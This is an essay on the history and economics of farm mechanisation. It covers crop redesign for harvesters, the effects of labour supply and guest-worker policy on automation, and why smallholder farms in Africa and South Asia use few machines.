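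Californian farmers were using 500 to 600 combines by 1888, according to the Giannini Foundation's history of the state's agriculture. By 1915 the manufacturer Holt was advertising that its machines, each pulled by 20 or more horses or mules, cut over 90% of California's wheat. Farmers in Michigan, where the combine was invented, did not accept it until about 1936, a century after its invention.

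Cotton was more like fruit because its bolls ripened at different times. Workers had to pick each field repeatedly, and a machine that damaged the plants would ruin the later pickings. Inventors patented cotton pickers from 1850 onwards, but the machines missed the cotton or filled it with bits of leaf. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes how John Rust, who had picked cotton as a child, found an answer in 1927. He remembered that his grandmother used to wet the spindle of her spinning wheel to make cotton stick to it, so he licked a nail and twirled it in some cotton, and the cotton stuck.

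A spindle picker pushes rows of wet, rotating spindles through the whole plant and pulls off whatever cotton they catch, so it doesn't need to locate the bolls. Growers made this easier by spraying the plants with a chemical that strips the leaves, and they accepted dirtier cotton because machine picking was much cheaper. Bainer cites a study of 63 machines in California in which machine picking cost $25.76 a bale, including the losses from cotton left in the field and the lower price for the rest, compared with $45.00 by hand.

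International Harvester began commercial production of mechanical cotton pickers in 1948. According to Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, machines picked 10% of American cotton by 1951 and 90% about sixteen years later. *Scientific American* had predicted in 1938 that mechanisation was 25 or 50 years away. It began sooner than that, though the forecast was fairly accurate about when it would finish.

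The mechanical cotton picker spread first in the West, where it could work four times as many hours a season as in the South. Even with a picker, Southern growers still had to hire people to hoe weeds until effective herbicides arrived in the mid-1950s. The machine had much less effect outside the United States. As late as 2000, farmers harvested only 20% of the world's cotton mechanically, according to *The Economics of Cotton Harvest Mechanization in the United States, 1920--1970* (Grove, 2000).

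### A tomato bred for a machine

The processing tomato, which goes into ketchup, sauce and paste, is the clearest case of people changing a crop to suit a machine. Tomato vines used to keep growing and setting fruit for weeks, so Californian crews picked the same field several times, filling boxes that held about 50 pounds each. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at UC Davis, began selecting for vines that set their fruit all at once and for tomatoes tough enough to survive rough handling (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010, *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California*).

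In 1949 Hanna began working with Coby Lorenzen, an engineer who by his own account knew "nothing about tomatoes". For nearly a decade they were "kind of the laughing stock around here", as one colleague put it. De la Peña (2013) reports that in their field tests some tomatoes burst when the blade cut the plant, others clung to the vine until the shaker pulped them, and others got through the machine but were crushed in the bin by the fruit above them. Hanna learned to "look at a plant mechanically", which meant putting flavour and appearance second. In 1959 the pair found a thick-skinned, oval tomato, the VF-145, that could get through the machine intact.

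The harvester cuts the whole plant at ground level, lifts it, shakes off the tomatoes and throws the vine back onto the field. This kills the plant, so any fruit that is still green is wasted. The tomatoes on Hanna's vines ripened at about the same time, so one harvest was enough. The machine never had to find ripe tomatoes among the leaves or grip them gently.

At first people still had to judge which tomatoes were ripe. About a dozen workers rode on each harvester, pulling green fruit, damaged fruit and lumps of earth off a moving belt. *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting* (Huffman, 2012) reports that harvesting took 5.3 hours of labour per ton by hand and 2.9 hours with the early machines. In the mid-1970s, manufacturers added electronic sensors that detected ripe tomatoes by colour and used jets of air to separate them from the rest. The sensors,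 together with better fields, varieties and shakers, cut the labour to 0.4 hours per ton.

About half of the total saving therefore came after the harvester had taken over the crop. Judging ripeness had also become much easier by then. The sensor scanned loose tomatoes on a belt a short distance away, whereas a picking robot has to detect ripeness in fruit still on the plant and half hidden by leaves.

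In 1963 about 60 machines picked roughly 1% of California's processing tomatoes. By 1968 more than 1,450 machines picked 95%. To use the machines, growers had to move to flatter land with more reliable irrigation and time their planting so that a whole field ripened together. Canneries adapted their equipment and stopped paying extra for hand-picked fruit.

| Machine | First attempts | Early use | General use |
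|---|---|---|---|
| Combine | 1835 | 500 to 600 machines in California, 1888 | Accepted in Michigan about 1936 |
| Tractor | Early 1900s (petrol) | 3.6% of US farms, 1920 | 80.8% of US farms, 1969 |
| Cotton picker | Patent in 1850 | 10% of US cotton, 1951 | 90%, about 1967 |
| Tomato harvester | 1949 | 1% of California's processing crop, 1963 | 95%, 1968 |

Cotton and tomato harvesters both failed for longer than they then took to replace hand picking. In 1962, adoption figures alone gave no reason to expect the tomato harvester to succeed. This is only slightly encouraging for makers of picking robots, because a table like this leaves out the machines that never succeeded.

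The harvester greatly benefited the tomato industry but harmed many of the people in it. Carlisle-Cummins (2015), in *From Ketchup to California Cuisine*, reports that more than four-fifths of California's tomato growers went out of business within five years and that an estimated 32,000 farm workers lost their jobs. Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated society's gross return on the research at around 1,000%. Nobody compensated the pickers for their lost wages, but Schmitz and Seckler calculated that the gain would still have been large if somebody had.

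Growth in the crop made up for some of the lost work. California produced about 3 million tons in 1965 and 12 million in 2010. Harvesting the 1965 crop by hand would have taken 15.9 million hours, while harvesting the 2010 crop at 0.4 hours a ton would have taken 4.8 million. Total harvest work therefore fell by about 70%, although the hours needed per ton fell by 92%.

Mechanising the tomato harvest may have required a labour shortage as well as a suitable tomato and a working machine. Growers bought harvesters in large numbers only when the end of the Bracero programme cut off their supply of Mexican guest workers. Bainer thought it "almost certain" that with plenty of labour, Californians would still have been picking tomatoes by hand in 1969.

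### Crops that can take a beating

Tomatoes for the fresh market have been much harder to mechanise, as we would expect if the harvester succeeded because canners accept some damage. In 2012, half a century after the VF-145, Huffman described machines for harvesting fresh tomatoes as largely experimental.

Apples show the same contrast. *Mechanical harvesting of hard cider apples shown to be more economical* (Cerza, 2022) reports that machines harvest nearly all of Europe's cider apples, while people pick nearly all American apples by hand. Bruising hardly matters if an apple is about to be crushed, but it greatly shortens how long a fresh apple keeps. The Cornell University study it describes found that machines could save money on cider orchards as small as five acres, and that the larger models cut harvest costs by more than half. Even so, few American cider growers use them.

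Many other crops fit the pattern. Michigan growers use machines to shake tart cherries off the tree, and the bruised fruit goes straight to the processing plant. Tree shakers for prunes and walnuts date from the labour shortages of the Second World War, and by 1969 three people with the right equipment could harvest 50 to 60 prune trees an hour. According to UC Davis, machines pick about 90% of the wine grapes crushed in the United States. They straddle the row and knock the grapes loose.

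Growers have also changed their vineyards to suit the machines. In CBS News' *Grape-Picking Robots Can Help Replace Manual Labor On Vineyards*, the UC Davis researcher Kaan Kurtural says that new equipment and a higher trellis have cut costs from $1.20 a vine to between 12 and 22 cents. A person drives the tractor that pulls these machines, so this is mechanisation rather than robotic automation, despite the headline.

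Machines harvest few of Florida's oranges, even though most of the fruit becomes juice, so bruising should not matter. Engineers have built several machines to shake the oranges down, but even at their peak, in the 2008/09 season, these machines harvested only about 7% of the acreage, and their share has fallen since. Ripe oranges stay firmly attached, so a machine has to shake hard enough to injure the tree. Late-season Valencia trees also carry next year's young fruit alongside the ripe crop. Researchers developed a chemical to loosen only the ripe oranges, but regulators had not approved it at the time of Huffman's article. Growers whose trees already had citrus greening disease were reluctant to shake them at all.

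Machines dig potatoes even for the fresh market, because a potato is tough enough to travel up a steel chain with the soil around it. So whether a crop suits bulk harvest depends on more than whether people eat it fresh. The crop also has to survive the machine, come away from the plant easily, and be ready all at once, unless the grower accepts losing whatever isn't ready.

### Robots that milk, weed and drive

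Crop redesign is a harder explanation to apply to milking robots, because they handle live animals one at a time, and each animal's soft body is slightly different. A cow walks into a stall, usually for food, and a robotic arm finds her teats with cameras or lasers and attaches the milking cups. Dairy farmers have been buying these robots since the 1990s, but apple growers are still waiting for robots to pick apples.

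Milking robots avoid many of the difficulties of working in an orchard. The cow comes to the robot and stands in roughly the same place each time, under a roof. If the robot's arm misses, it can try again without spoiling anything. Farmers can also breed from cows whose teats are well placed for the machine. Cows need milking every day of the year, so a robot that worked 20 hours a day would run for 7,300 hours a year. That is about eight times the 900 hours that economists assume for an apple robot, so the purchase price would be spread over many more hours of work.

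Weeding robots work outdoors, but their task is more forgiving than picking. A camera-guided weeder has to tell crops from weeds and hit the weeds with a blade, a spray or a laser. It can destroy what it aims at, and a missed weed costs much less than a bruised apple. Driverless tractors have an easier task still because they pull the same equipment over the same ground as tractors with drivers, and don't handle individual plants. This probably helps explain why growers have already bought hundreds of driverless orchard sprayers but hardly any picking robots.

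Driverless machines also have less labour left to save, because the big reduction in field labour came when tractors replaced horses. A tractor driver already covers many acres in a day, so replacing the driver saves little in wages per acre.

### Rebuilding the orchard

Apple growers can't shake down fruit for the fresh market, but they can change the size, shape and spacing of their trees. Traditional apple trees stand 20 feet or more apart and can grow over 16 feet tall, with fruit deep inside a bushy canopy. In newer orchards, growers use rootstocks that keep the trees small, plant them close together and tie the branches to wires, forming narrow fruiting walls that suit picking robots.

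Tree shape matters so much because a robot has to succeed at several steps in a row to pick a fruit. Vougioukas and colleagues point out that if each of five steps works 95% of the time, the robot picks only 77% of the fruit. A better camera improves one of those steps, while a flatter tree makes the fruit easier to see and reach.

Growers also adopted fruiting walls because the trees produce more and better fruit and let human pickers work faster. V-shaped trees can yield about 20% more Fuji apples than upright ones, but some of the fruit grows on the back of the wall, where a robot has trouble reaching it. The higher yield still gives growers who rely on human crews a good reason to plant V-shaped trees.

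Karkee, Vougioukas and colleagues report in *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Tree Pruning and Thinning* that the new orchards' fruiting walls have so far increased total labour, because they need so much extra training and pruning. Tractor-mounted hedge cutters can trim the walls, but they can't cut selectively, and the benefit is marginal at best. Two robots have been tested, but neither is on the market. One prunes selectively and succeeded in 58% of its attempts in its first field test. The other thins blossom and removed up to 60% of the flowers, at six seconds per cluster.

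Replanting is slow as well. Hanna could try a new batch of tomatoes every year, and a grower could switch varieties the following spring. An apple grower has to pull out trees that are still producing, pay for new ones and wait several years for a proper crop. That wait can make planting unprofitable when interest rates are high. According to the Giannini Foundation's history, turning Californian wheat fields into orchards in the late nineteenth century broke even at interest rates of about 10% to 13% and lost money above 15%. Today's apple growers also have to choose a tree shape for a robot that doesn't yet exist.

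### When the task disappears

Most of the jobs that Californian tomato pickers held in 1955 were gone by 1968, even though an exposure score calculated in 1955 would have been very low. Pickers had to spot red fruit under the leaves, judge whether it was ripe, and pull it off without crushing it. No machine could do these things in a field at the time, and they are still difficult for robots.

Sugar beet is another crop where the tasks themselves changed. A natural beet seed is a cluster that sprouts several plants, and workers used to thin the seedlings by hand. During the Second World War, Californian growers switched to processed seed that came close to producing one plant each, which removed much of the need for thinning. Sugar factories also agreed to take beets that the crude new harvesters had trimmed badly. A low exposure score can therefore be right about what machines can do but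 poorly predict whether the job will survive.

Machines harvested 75% of American vegetables and melons and 55% of fruit, according to an estimate from 2000 quoted by Huffman. Crops grown for processing were more likely to be harvested by machine than those sold fresh. Very little of this harvesting used machines that could pick selectively.

Still, redesign depends on buyers accepting a different product. Canners and makers of juice and cider will take fruit that shoppers would leave on the shelf. The VF-145 tomato had little flavour, which mattered less in ketchup than in a salad. Shoppers may be more flexible than growers fear. Researchers found that people could get used to sweet cherries without stems, which a machine could knock off the tree, cutting harvest labour costs by 80% to 90%. But engineers had built prototype lettuce harvesters by 1969, and workers were still cutting iceberg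 lettuce by hand in 2012.

It is also hard to predict which redesigns will work. By 1955, Hanna and Lorenzen had been trying for six years and their tomatoes were still getting crushed, but their work would soon transform the industry. Florida's engineers had working orange harvesters and a chemical to loosen the fruit, but growers still picked more than 90% of the crop by hand.

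## How the supply of farm workers affects automation

A grower who can hire enough pickers at an affordable wage has little reason to buy a machine, and engineers have little reason to build one. Farm work may therefore have resisted automation partly because labour was cheap and available. Economists use the term "induced innovation" for the idea that people put more effort into inventing and adopting ways to use less labour when it becomes scarce or expensive.

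In theory, a shortage of workers can also discourage invention. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2020) gives the example of a new fertiliser, which lets the same workers produce more. Inventions like this are worth more when there are more workers to use them, so a labour shortage shrinks their market. But a grower won't pay more for a machine that replaces workers than the wages it saves, so low wages limit what its inventor can charge. Picking robots replace workers, so we should expect cheap labour to hold them back.

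### The end of the Bracero programme

The best test of this idea came at the end of 1964, when the US government closed the Bracero programme. The programme had let Mexicans work temporarily in the United States since 1942, and it came to supply farms with almost half a million seasonal workers a year. President Kennedy had said that it harmed the wages and job prospects of American farm workers, and the government ended it to improve both.

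In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) tested whether losing the braceros raised farm wages. They collected the number of braceros in each state from government archives and sorted the states into three groups. In the first group, Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas, braceros had made up more than 20% of hired seasonal farm workers in 1955. The second group had a smaller share, and the third had none. If losing the braceros raised wages, they should have risen fastest in the first group, which lost the largest share of its workers.

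After 1964, farm wages followed similar paths in the states with many braceros and those with few, and rose more slowly in both than in the states with none. The paper calculates that in a state where braceros had been 30% of the seasonal workforce, wages should have risen by about 12% if growers kept farming in the same way, or by about 3% if they could only add more of the equipment they already used. The data are inconsistent with both predictions.

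American workers did not get more jobs either. Clemens and colleagues found that the most exposed states lost roughly a third of their hired seasonal labour, and that growers replaced little of it in the years just after. The same Mexican workers do not seem to have come back illegally. More than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise substantially in the next few years.

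Growers coped with the labour shortage in different ways depending on the crop. If a machine already existed, they bought it. Few Californian growers used the tomato harvester until the braceros left, although it had been available since the late 1950s. Ohio's tomato growers, who were unaffected, did not rush to buy harvesters then. This is good evidence that the shortage determined when California switched, although the two states may have differed in other ways. The evidence from cotton and sugar beet also supports this, but it is weaker.

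Most of the crops that relied on braceros had no comparable machine. They included strawberries, lettuce, asparagus, celery, cucumbers, citrus and melons. Clemens and his co-authors tracked the production of six crops without a machine. Production of five of them had large and lasting declines in the states that had depended on braceros, compared with other states. Tomato and cotton production fell only modestly and soon recovered.

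So when growers lost their workers and had no machine to buy, they grew less. This also helps explain why wages didn't rise much even for these crops. A grower will raise pay only until it makes more sense to plant something else or leave the field empty.

Inventors did respond to the shortage. San used a text search to match patents to crops and found that, after 1964, patenting rose sharply for the crops that had relied most on braceros compared with other crops. It stayed high for more than fifteen years, and the increase was greatest for the tasks that needed the most labour. Farm values also fell further in the counties that lost more braceros, which suggests that farm owners neither expected nor wanted the programme to end. That makes it less likely that it ended because new machines had already made the workers unnecessary.

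But patents did not always lead to working machines. Strawberries and lettuce were among the crops without one in 1965, and workers still harvest both by hand. Cheap labour therefore seems to explain why Californians kept picking tomatoes by hand for several years after they could have bought a harvester. It explains much less about strawberries, because inventors responded to the shortage by working on such crops but did not produce a machine that could do the job. A longer shortage might have achieved more, but growers eventually found other workers, including many without legal status and, more recently, a new generation of guest workers.

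### The growth of H-2A

The H-2A visa lets American employers hire foreign workers for seasonal farm jobs that they cannot fill locally. According to Charlton, the number of people in H-2A jobs grew from just over 50,000 in 2006 to close to 400,000 in 2025. The official count for fiscal 2025 was a record 398,258 certified positions (Wallace, 2026, *Trump's farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year*). H-2A is now almost as large as the Bracero programme was.

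A larger supply of guest workers should reduce investment in robots, partly because growers would worry less about having no crew at harvest. The effect is probably weaker than the hourly wage alone would lead one to expect, because an H-2A employer also has to house the workers, pay for their travel and guarantee them at least three-quarters of the hours in the contract. Hardly any growers had a picking robot to buy, so the programme's growth doesn't show that they prefer people to robots.

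Growers who buy a useful machine sometimes use it alongside guest workers. Agri-Pulse's *How technology can help solve agriculture's labor woes* describes a Virginia grower, Jim Saunders, who responded to rising H-2A wages by buying three mechanical pruners at $30,000 each. The pruners trim boxwood shrubs about three times as fast as hand shears. Saunders still employed 110 H-2A workers and planned to buy two more machines.

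### The fight over guest workers' pay

H-2A employers must pay at least the adverse effect wage rate, a minimum meant to stop guest workers from undercutting American ones. It dates from 1963, near the end of the Bracero programme. Until 2025 the Labor Department generally set it at the average farmworker wage in each state or region, using a USDA survey.

Farm employers had been pressing for lower wage rates. In August 2025 USDA discontinued the survey, and a federal court in Louisiana then threw out the existing wage rule without opposition from the Labor Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *H-2A Seasonal Farmworker Wage Rule Clears White House Review* (2025).

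The replacement, the Department of Labor's *Adverse Effect Wage Rate Methodology for the Temporary Employment of H-2A Nonimmigrants* (2025), took effect on 2 October 2025. It bases the minimum on a different government survey, which Wallace notes covers mostly nonfarm employers. It also divides jobs into two skill levels and lets employers pay guest workers less because they receive free housing. That deduction is $1 to $3 an hour, according to Mondaq's *Client Alert DOL Issues Interim Final Rule Overhauling H-2A AEWRs*, and employers must still offer American workers in the same jobs the full rate.

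The department expected 92% of jobs to fall into the lower skill level, where the minimum is roughly the 17th percentile of pay. In California the lowest legal wage for H-2A workers fell from $19.97 an hour to $16.90, the state's general minimum wage. The department estimated that the new formula would shift about $2.46 billion a year from workers to employers.

This change discourages investment in robots. California's cut was about 15%. A cut of that size for Washington's apple pickers would lower the break-even price of a robot for Gala apples from $79,000 to about $17,000, on the assumptions Charlton and colleagues used in 2025.

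The lower rates may not last. The United Farm Workers union, its foundation and 18 farmworkers sued over the rule in November 2025. On 26 August 2026, Judge Kirk Sherriff ruled that the department had not properly considered whether the rule protected American workers, and had wrongly skipped public comment. *Trump Administration's H-2A Farmworker Wage Rule Struck Down by Federal Judge* (Clayton, 2026) reports that farm groups were disappointed.

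Sherriff left the rule in force for the time being, because striking it down immediately could have left the programme with no wage rates. Wallace reports that the department has until 30 December 2026 to replace the rule. If the department misses the deadline, wages return to the rates set under the Biden administration. Growers may also owe workers back pay.

Higher wages would make robots more attractive again, but growers may not buy them quickly. A robot has to pay for itself over about ten years, and the wage formula could change twice in fifteen months, so growers who can't tell what pickers will cost next year have a good reason to wait.

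### Immigration enforcement

More than 40% of US farmworkers are undocumented, according to figures cited in Legal Ruralism's *The robots are coming to the Salad Bowl* (2026), a blog post about automation in California's Salinas Valley, so immigration raids could reduce the workforce much faster than any change in the wage rules. President Trump paused raids on farms in June 2025 after Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins warned that farmers were uneasy, but the pause did not last. By October the Labor Department was warning of "supply shock-induced food shortages".

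So far, fear seems to have kept more people away from work than arrests have. Michigan State University and the California Farm Bureau surveyed more than 500 Californian farmers in late 2025 and early 2026. Less than 1% said they had lost workers directly to enforcement, but about 15% had lost workers to fear of it, according to FreshPlaza's *California survey links enforcement fears to farm labor losses*. These percentages count farms rather than workers, and some farms lost many workers. In Mid Valley Times' *Survey finds raids impacted California farm production* (2026), the Orange County farmer Mark Lopez said about 60% of his 160 workers stayed away for two to three months. Agents never raided his farm, but workers had seen them at local petrol stations and hardware stores.

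Immigration enforcement encourages growers to invest in robots, because their workers may be deported or stay home out of fear. But a grower who loses a crew mid-harvest can't replace it with a robot that week, and a two-month scare may not justify buying a machine that has to work for ten years to recover its cost.

Growers' responses to earlier shortages suggest that they try other remedies, especially higher wages, before they turn to machines. Valley Voice's *Report assesses how farms adapt to labor shortages* (2025) describes a study that found farmers who were short of workers were 21% more likely to raise wages in the same season and 9% more likely to change how they grew their crops. In the following season, they were 9% more likely to raise wages and 5% more likely to adopt labour-saving technology.

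A long-term decline in the supply of farm workers may matter more to companies deciding whether to develop a robot than a raid or a court deadline, because a company that needs ten years to develop one can plan around a gradual decline more easily. In *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, Charlton, Taylor and colleagues argue that US farms face such a decline as education improves in the regions that have traditionally sent them workers. The rapid growth of H-2A is a reason for some caution, though, because it shows that growers can still recruit abroad if they are willing to bear the cost.

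### Whether automation reduces farm jobs

If robots do arrive, they may not reduce farm employment as much as people expect. *Workforce Implications From Farm Automation* (Hill, Charlton and Taylor, 2025) argues that automation can raise both employment and wages by increasing farm production and creating better-paid, more desirable jobs in related businesses. A cheaper harvest might lead a grower to plant more, for example, which would mean more work for packers, drivers and mechanics. *The Assumption About Farm Automation That May Be Wrong* (Quinton, 2026) reports that researchers at UC Davis found that farm automation doesn't displace workers. They concluded that it changes how people do the work but still depends on human knowledge.

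Higher output does not always make up for the work a machine replaces. After the tomato harvester arrived, total harvest work fell by about 70% even though California's crop quadrupled. An apple robot would probably also reduce total harvest work. In the 2025 budget for Gala apples, picking an acre by hand takes 120 hours. With a robot, the follow-up crew would work 48 hours and the operator about eight, so growers would have to sell more than twice as many apples to keep total harvest hours the same. That seems unlikely in an industry that was recently in a slump.

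Hill and colleagues' argument is stronger when growers automate because their workers have already left. After 1964, growers who had no machine reduced production, so they also needed fewer people to plant, weed and pack. A robot that kept such a farm in business would save some of those jobs. Hill and colleagues say the effects depend on why growers adopt the technology. A robot will put people out of work if a grower buys it because it is cheaper than the existing crew, but it may not if the crew has already gone.

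There is little direct evidence yet about the newest machines. Hankins, Kim and Villacis (2026), in *Automation or Augmentation?*, expect AI to help many farm workers do their jobs and replace some of them, but they acknowledge that detailed data for agriculture are limited. They also expect large farms to adopt expensive machines first, as happened with earlier technology. Only 13% of small family farms use yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps, compared with 68% of large ones. Jobs could therefore move from small farms to large ones even if total employment did not fall.

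San points out that automation can also slow further automation. If machines put people out of work, the extra supply of labour lowers wages, which makes the next machine harder to sell. By the same reasoning, office workers displaced by AI could delay fruit-picking robots, but only if many of them were willing to pick fruit.

### What farmworkers object to

"We don't want to be replaced by machines," one advocate for immigrant farmworkers said in CBS News' *Automation in agriculture offers solutions for farmers, but workers fear for their jobs*. The worry is reasonable, since Legal Ruralism cites an estimate that automating strawberry picking could eliminate nearly 30,000 farmworker jobs in California alone.

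Supporters of automation often defend it by saying that growers can't find enough workers, which is partly true. Legal Ruralism argues that the shortage "is real, but it is not natural", because the government has driven workers away while cutting the pay of the guest workers who remain. If a raid frightens off a crew and a robot later replaces it, a survey of the farm's current workers will show that the robot displaced nobody, though the former crew may disagree.

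Another reply is that the remaining jobs will be better. They may well be easier on workers' backs, but new technology does not always make work easier overall. In *Working like machines*, Siegmann, Ivosevic and Visser (2021) found that modernising Dutch greenhouses could create more jobs and make them more secure, but that people also had to work more intensely and lost some of their entitlement to rest. *Harvesting perspectives* uses interviews with farm workers to examine their concerns about privacy, safety and inclusion, and argues that plans for farm robots often put business needs ahead of workers' needs.

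Robot developers also promise retraining. The head of Reservoir, which runs a robot-testing farm in Salinas, says that automation should "augment the workforce, not replace it", and Reservoir now offers training with a local college. UC Merced's *Technology Revolution in Agriculture Needs Investment in Humans as Well as Machines* (2026) reports that 16.5% of 10,856 people surveyed in Central Valley farming communities were interested in agricultural technology training, more than three times as many as wanted general agriculture courses. The main obstacles to training were childcare, poor internet access and inflexible timetables.

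Better access would help, but a Salinas community organiser quoted by Legal Ruralism points out that "not every displaced worker will become a robot mechanic." In the 2025 apple budget, for example, one operator looks after two robots that together pick as much as six or seven people. Some of the displaced workers could repair robots or pick the fruit that the robots miss, but most would need to find other work.

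## Why smallholder farms use few machines

Many of the world's farmers don't have the use of a tractor. Most farmers are smallholders, who work plots commonly under two hectares, mostly with family labour. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* (2025) estimates that there are 571 million farms worldwide. About 85% are smaller than two hectares, and together these occupy only 9% of agricultural land. India and China together have more than half of all farms, and sub-Saharan Africa has about 15%.

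Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa rely almost entirely on their own strength on 60% to 80% of cultivated land, according to FAO's *Sustainable Agricultural Mechanization* (2018), which uses data mostly from around 2000. allAfrica's *Breaking Hoe* gave a similar figure of 65% in 2025, though it may be repeating an older estimate. In South Asia, human muscle supplies about 30% of the power for preparing land, according to George Herald's *Mechanised agriculture essential in sub-Saharan Africa* (2017).

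It is unlikely that farmers still use hoes because they like them. Hoeing burns 8 to 10 kilocalories a minute, about three times the rate that FAO considers tolerable for operating farm equipment. In much of the region, prisoners sentenced to hard labour have to hoe.

The machines that smallholder farms lack are usually tractors and threshers, which American farmers adopted generations ago. These machines don't need to recognise a ripe fruit or find a stem behind a leaf, so the difficulties that have held back picking robots can't explain why smallholders don't have them.

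### The cost of owning a machine

Low wages make it hard for any labour-saving machine to cover its price, and much of the work on a small farm is unpaid. A machine that saves a family a week of hoeing leaves them with more money only if they can use that week to earn wages or grow more.

A small farm also has little work for a machine, since a tractor can plough a hectare in a few hours. The land may be scattered, too. CSAM (2021), the United Nations' centre for farm mechanisation in Asia and the Pacific, reports that the average holding in Bangladesh shrank from 0.91 hectares in 1980 to 0.68 in 2000, with holdings often split into plots in several places. Even small two-wheeled tractors lose a lot of time turning in such fields. Steep slopes can tip a tractor over, and a harvester built for a single crop in straight rows doesn't work where beans grow among the maize.

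Running costs are also a problem. *Mechanizing Africa's farms won't work unless we do it differently*, by FAO's deputy head (Bechdol, 2026), describes idle equipment across the continent, spare parts that farmers cannot get, and maintenance bills larger than a farm's income.

Figures from Bangladesh show how much farm size matters. For *Agricultural Mechanization Policy in Bangladesh*, Bakhtiar, Mahzab and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 people who run combine harvesters as a business. A combine costs about $32,000 before subsidies. The average operator harvests 84 hectares a year for 216 farmers. The reported profits imply that these farmers pay about $124 a hectare, of which $64 covers running costs.

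A combine bought at full price costs about $6,400 a year to own, before running costs, if it lasts ten years and the buyer pays 15% interest. The 15% is the average rate on the operators' loans for down payments.

| Hectares harvested a year | Owner's cost per hectare, full price | Owner's cost per hectare, 50% subsidy | Price of hiring a combine, per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,440 | $3,380 | $124 |
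| 50 | $192 | $131 | $124 |
| 84 | $140 | $104 | $124 |

A farmer with one hectare would pay about fifty times as much to own the machine as to hire it. Hand labour is also far cheaper than owning the machine. Household data in the same report imply that all the labour for a season of rice, not just the harvesting, costs about $280 a hectare.

On these assumptions, a combine bought at full price has to harvest about 107 hectares a year to match the hire price, which is more than the average operator manages. The 50% subsidy lowers that to 56 hectares. Bakhtiar and colleagues estimate that abolishing import tariffs would cut the price by at least a quarter. That would lower the requirement to about 80 hectares, so the average operator could just about match the hire price without a subsidy.

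The same reasoning applies to a power tiller, a two-wheeled tractor that the driver walks behind. A farmer quoted in the International Food Policy Research Institute's *Agricultural mechanization in Bangladesh* (2023) said that having a field tilled for rice cost 2,500 to 2,800 taka for 56 decimals (a little under a quarter of a hectare), or roughly $110 to $125 a hectare. A farmer with one hectare should therefore buy a tiller only if the purchase, fuel and repairs come to less than that per crop. With fifty hectares, the hire charges would be about $6,000 per crop, so buying would make much more sense.

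Even people with enough customers may struggle to borrow the money for a machine. Only 6% of the combine operators had a bank loan for theirs, and about half had borrowed from informal lenders such as relatives or moneylenders. Loans for repairs cost 31% a year on average. Operators often need these loans at short notice, because nearly all the combines break down at some point and lose an average of 12 working days a year.

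### When farmers want a plough

In 1970 the economists Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan used the idea of induced innovation to explain why farming had developed differently in the United States and Japan. American farmers had plenty of land but few workers, so they adopted machines that let each worker farm more land. Japanese farmers had little land and many workers, so they first adopted better seeds and more fertiliser, which raised the yield of each hectare.

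Much of sub-Saharan Africa had plenty of land for each farmer, as America did, but farmers there kept using hoes. Prabhu Pingali, Yves Bigot and Hans Binswanger proposed an explanation in 1987. Where land is abundant, a farmer can clear a patch of forest with fire, grow crops on it for a few years and then leave it to recover. The fire leaves soft soil with few weeds, so there is little need to plough, and the remaining tree stumps would damage a plough.

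As the population grows and towns buy more food, farmers return to the same land sooner. Grass takes over, and burning no longer clears it because the roots survive. Preparing the soil by hand then takes so much work that a plough becomes worth paying for, whether an ox or a tractor pulls it. On this view, a tractor offered before then saves the farmer very little, however well it works.

The theory also predicts that machines will take over heavy work, such as ploughing, threshing and milling, before work that needs judgement, such as weeding or picking. This is roughly what happened. Pingali's *Agricultural Mechanization* describes how labour-saving technology spread on an unprecedented scale over half a century in every developing region except sub-Saharan Africa, as farmers looked for more power to prepare land, harvest and thresh.

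Tractors spread quickly in Bangladesh despite its very small farms and large rural workforce, which suggests that scarce labour is not the only reason to mechanise. Ahmed and Takeshima (2020), in *Evolution of agricultural mechanization in Bangladesh*, conclude that until the mid-2000s the growth came mainly from new technology that greatly increased the demand for power to prepare land. Irrigation, for example, lets a farmer grow an extra crop in the dry season, which means preparing the same field more often and in less time.

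This supports Pingali, Bigot and Binswanger, but Hayami and Ruttan's theory helps to explain what came next. Real farm wages in Bangladesh rose by 30% between 2011 and 2018, and combines then spread quickly. The government began a large subsidy programme at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread was due to wages.

Neither theory fully explains Africa today. Many African farmers now crop their land almost every year, which should make a plough worthwhile, but tractors are still scarce. Part of the reason must be that farmers who want a tractor can't get one at a reasonable price.

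### Why state tractor schemes failed

In 1961 sub-Saharan Africa had more tractors than Asia, 172,000 compared with 120,000. By 2000 it had 221,000 and Asia had 6 million. These figures, which FAO calls "somewhat poignant", exaggerate Africa's early lead, because most of the region's tractors in 1961 were on large, mostly white-owned farms in South Africa. Smallholders never had many tractors.

After independence, many governments tried to change this. In the 1960s and early 1970s, they bought tractors and hired them out to small farmers through the civil service. The Geita Block scheme in Tanzania used a World Bank loan to provide more than 157 tractors. Nearly all of these services had closed by the late 1990s, and journalists photographed the "graveyards" of broken machines.

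The drivers worked under civil service rules, so they had no incentive to work long hours during the ploughing season, when farmers needed them most. They also had to travel between small farms scattered over a wide area. Poor maintenance kept many tractors out of use, and repairs had to wait for spare parts and official approval. The tractors earned money only while ploughing, and they spent too little time doing it.

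Scale and money were not enough in an earlier British project either. From 1946 the colonial authorities planned to grow groundnuts on more than a million hectares, mostly in what is now Tanzania, using tractors, some of them converted tanks. They had not analysed the soil properly, and the heavy machines compacted it. The authorities gave up after about five years.

FAO reasonably warns against drawing broad conclusions from the state schemes, because they held less than 20% of the tractors in most countries. When the Geita scheme failed, private operators and larger farmers bought its tractors and ploughed for smallholders across northern Tanzania, and sometimes in Kenya, so smallholders would evidently hire the same machines under different management. But private owners didn't mechanize smallholder farming on a large scale. Outside South Africa, the number of tractors in the region peaked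 at about 134,000 in 1985.

Donors then turned to simpler equipment, with no more success. Researchers spent over $50 million developing wheeled tool carriers for oxen to pull. The carriers worked well in workshops and on experimental fields, but farmers throughout Africa rejected them. Oxen are also impractical in many wetter areas, where the tsetse fly spreads a disease that kills cattle.

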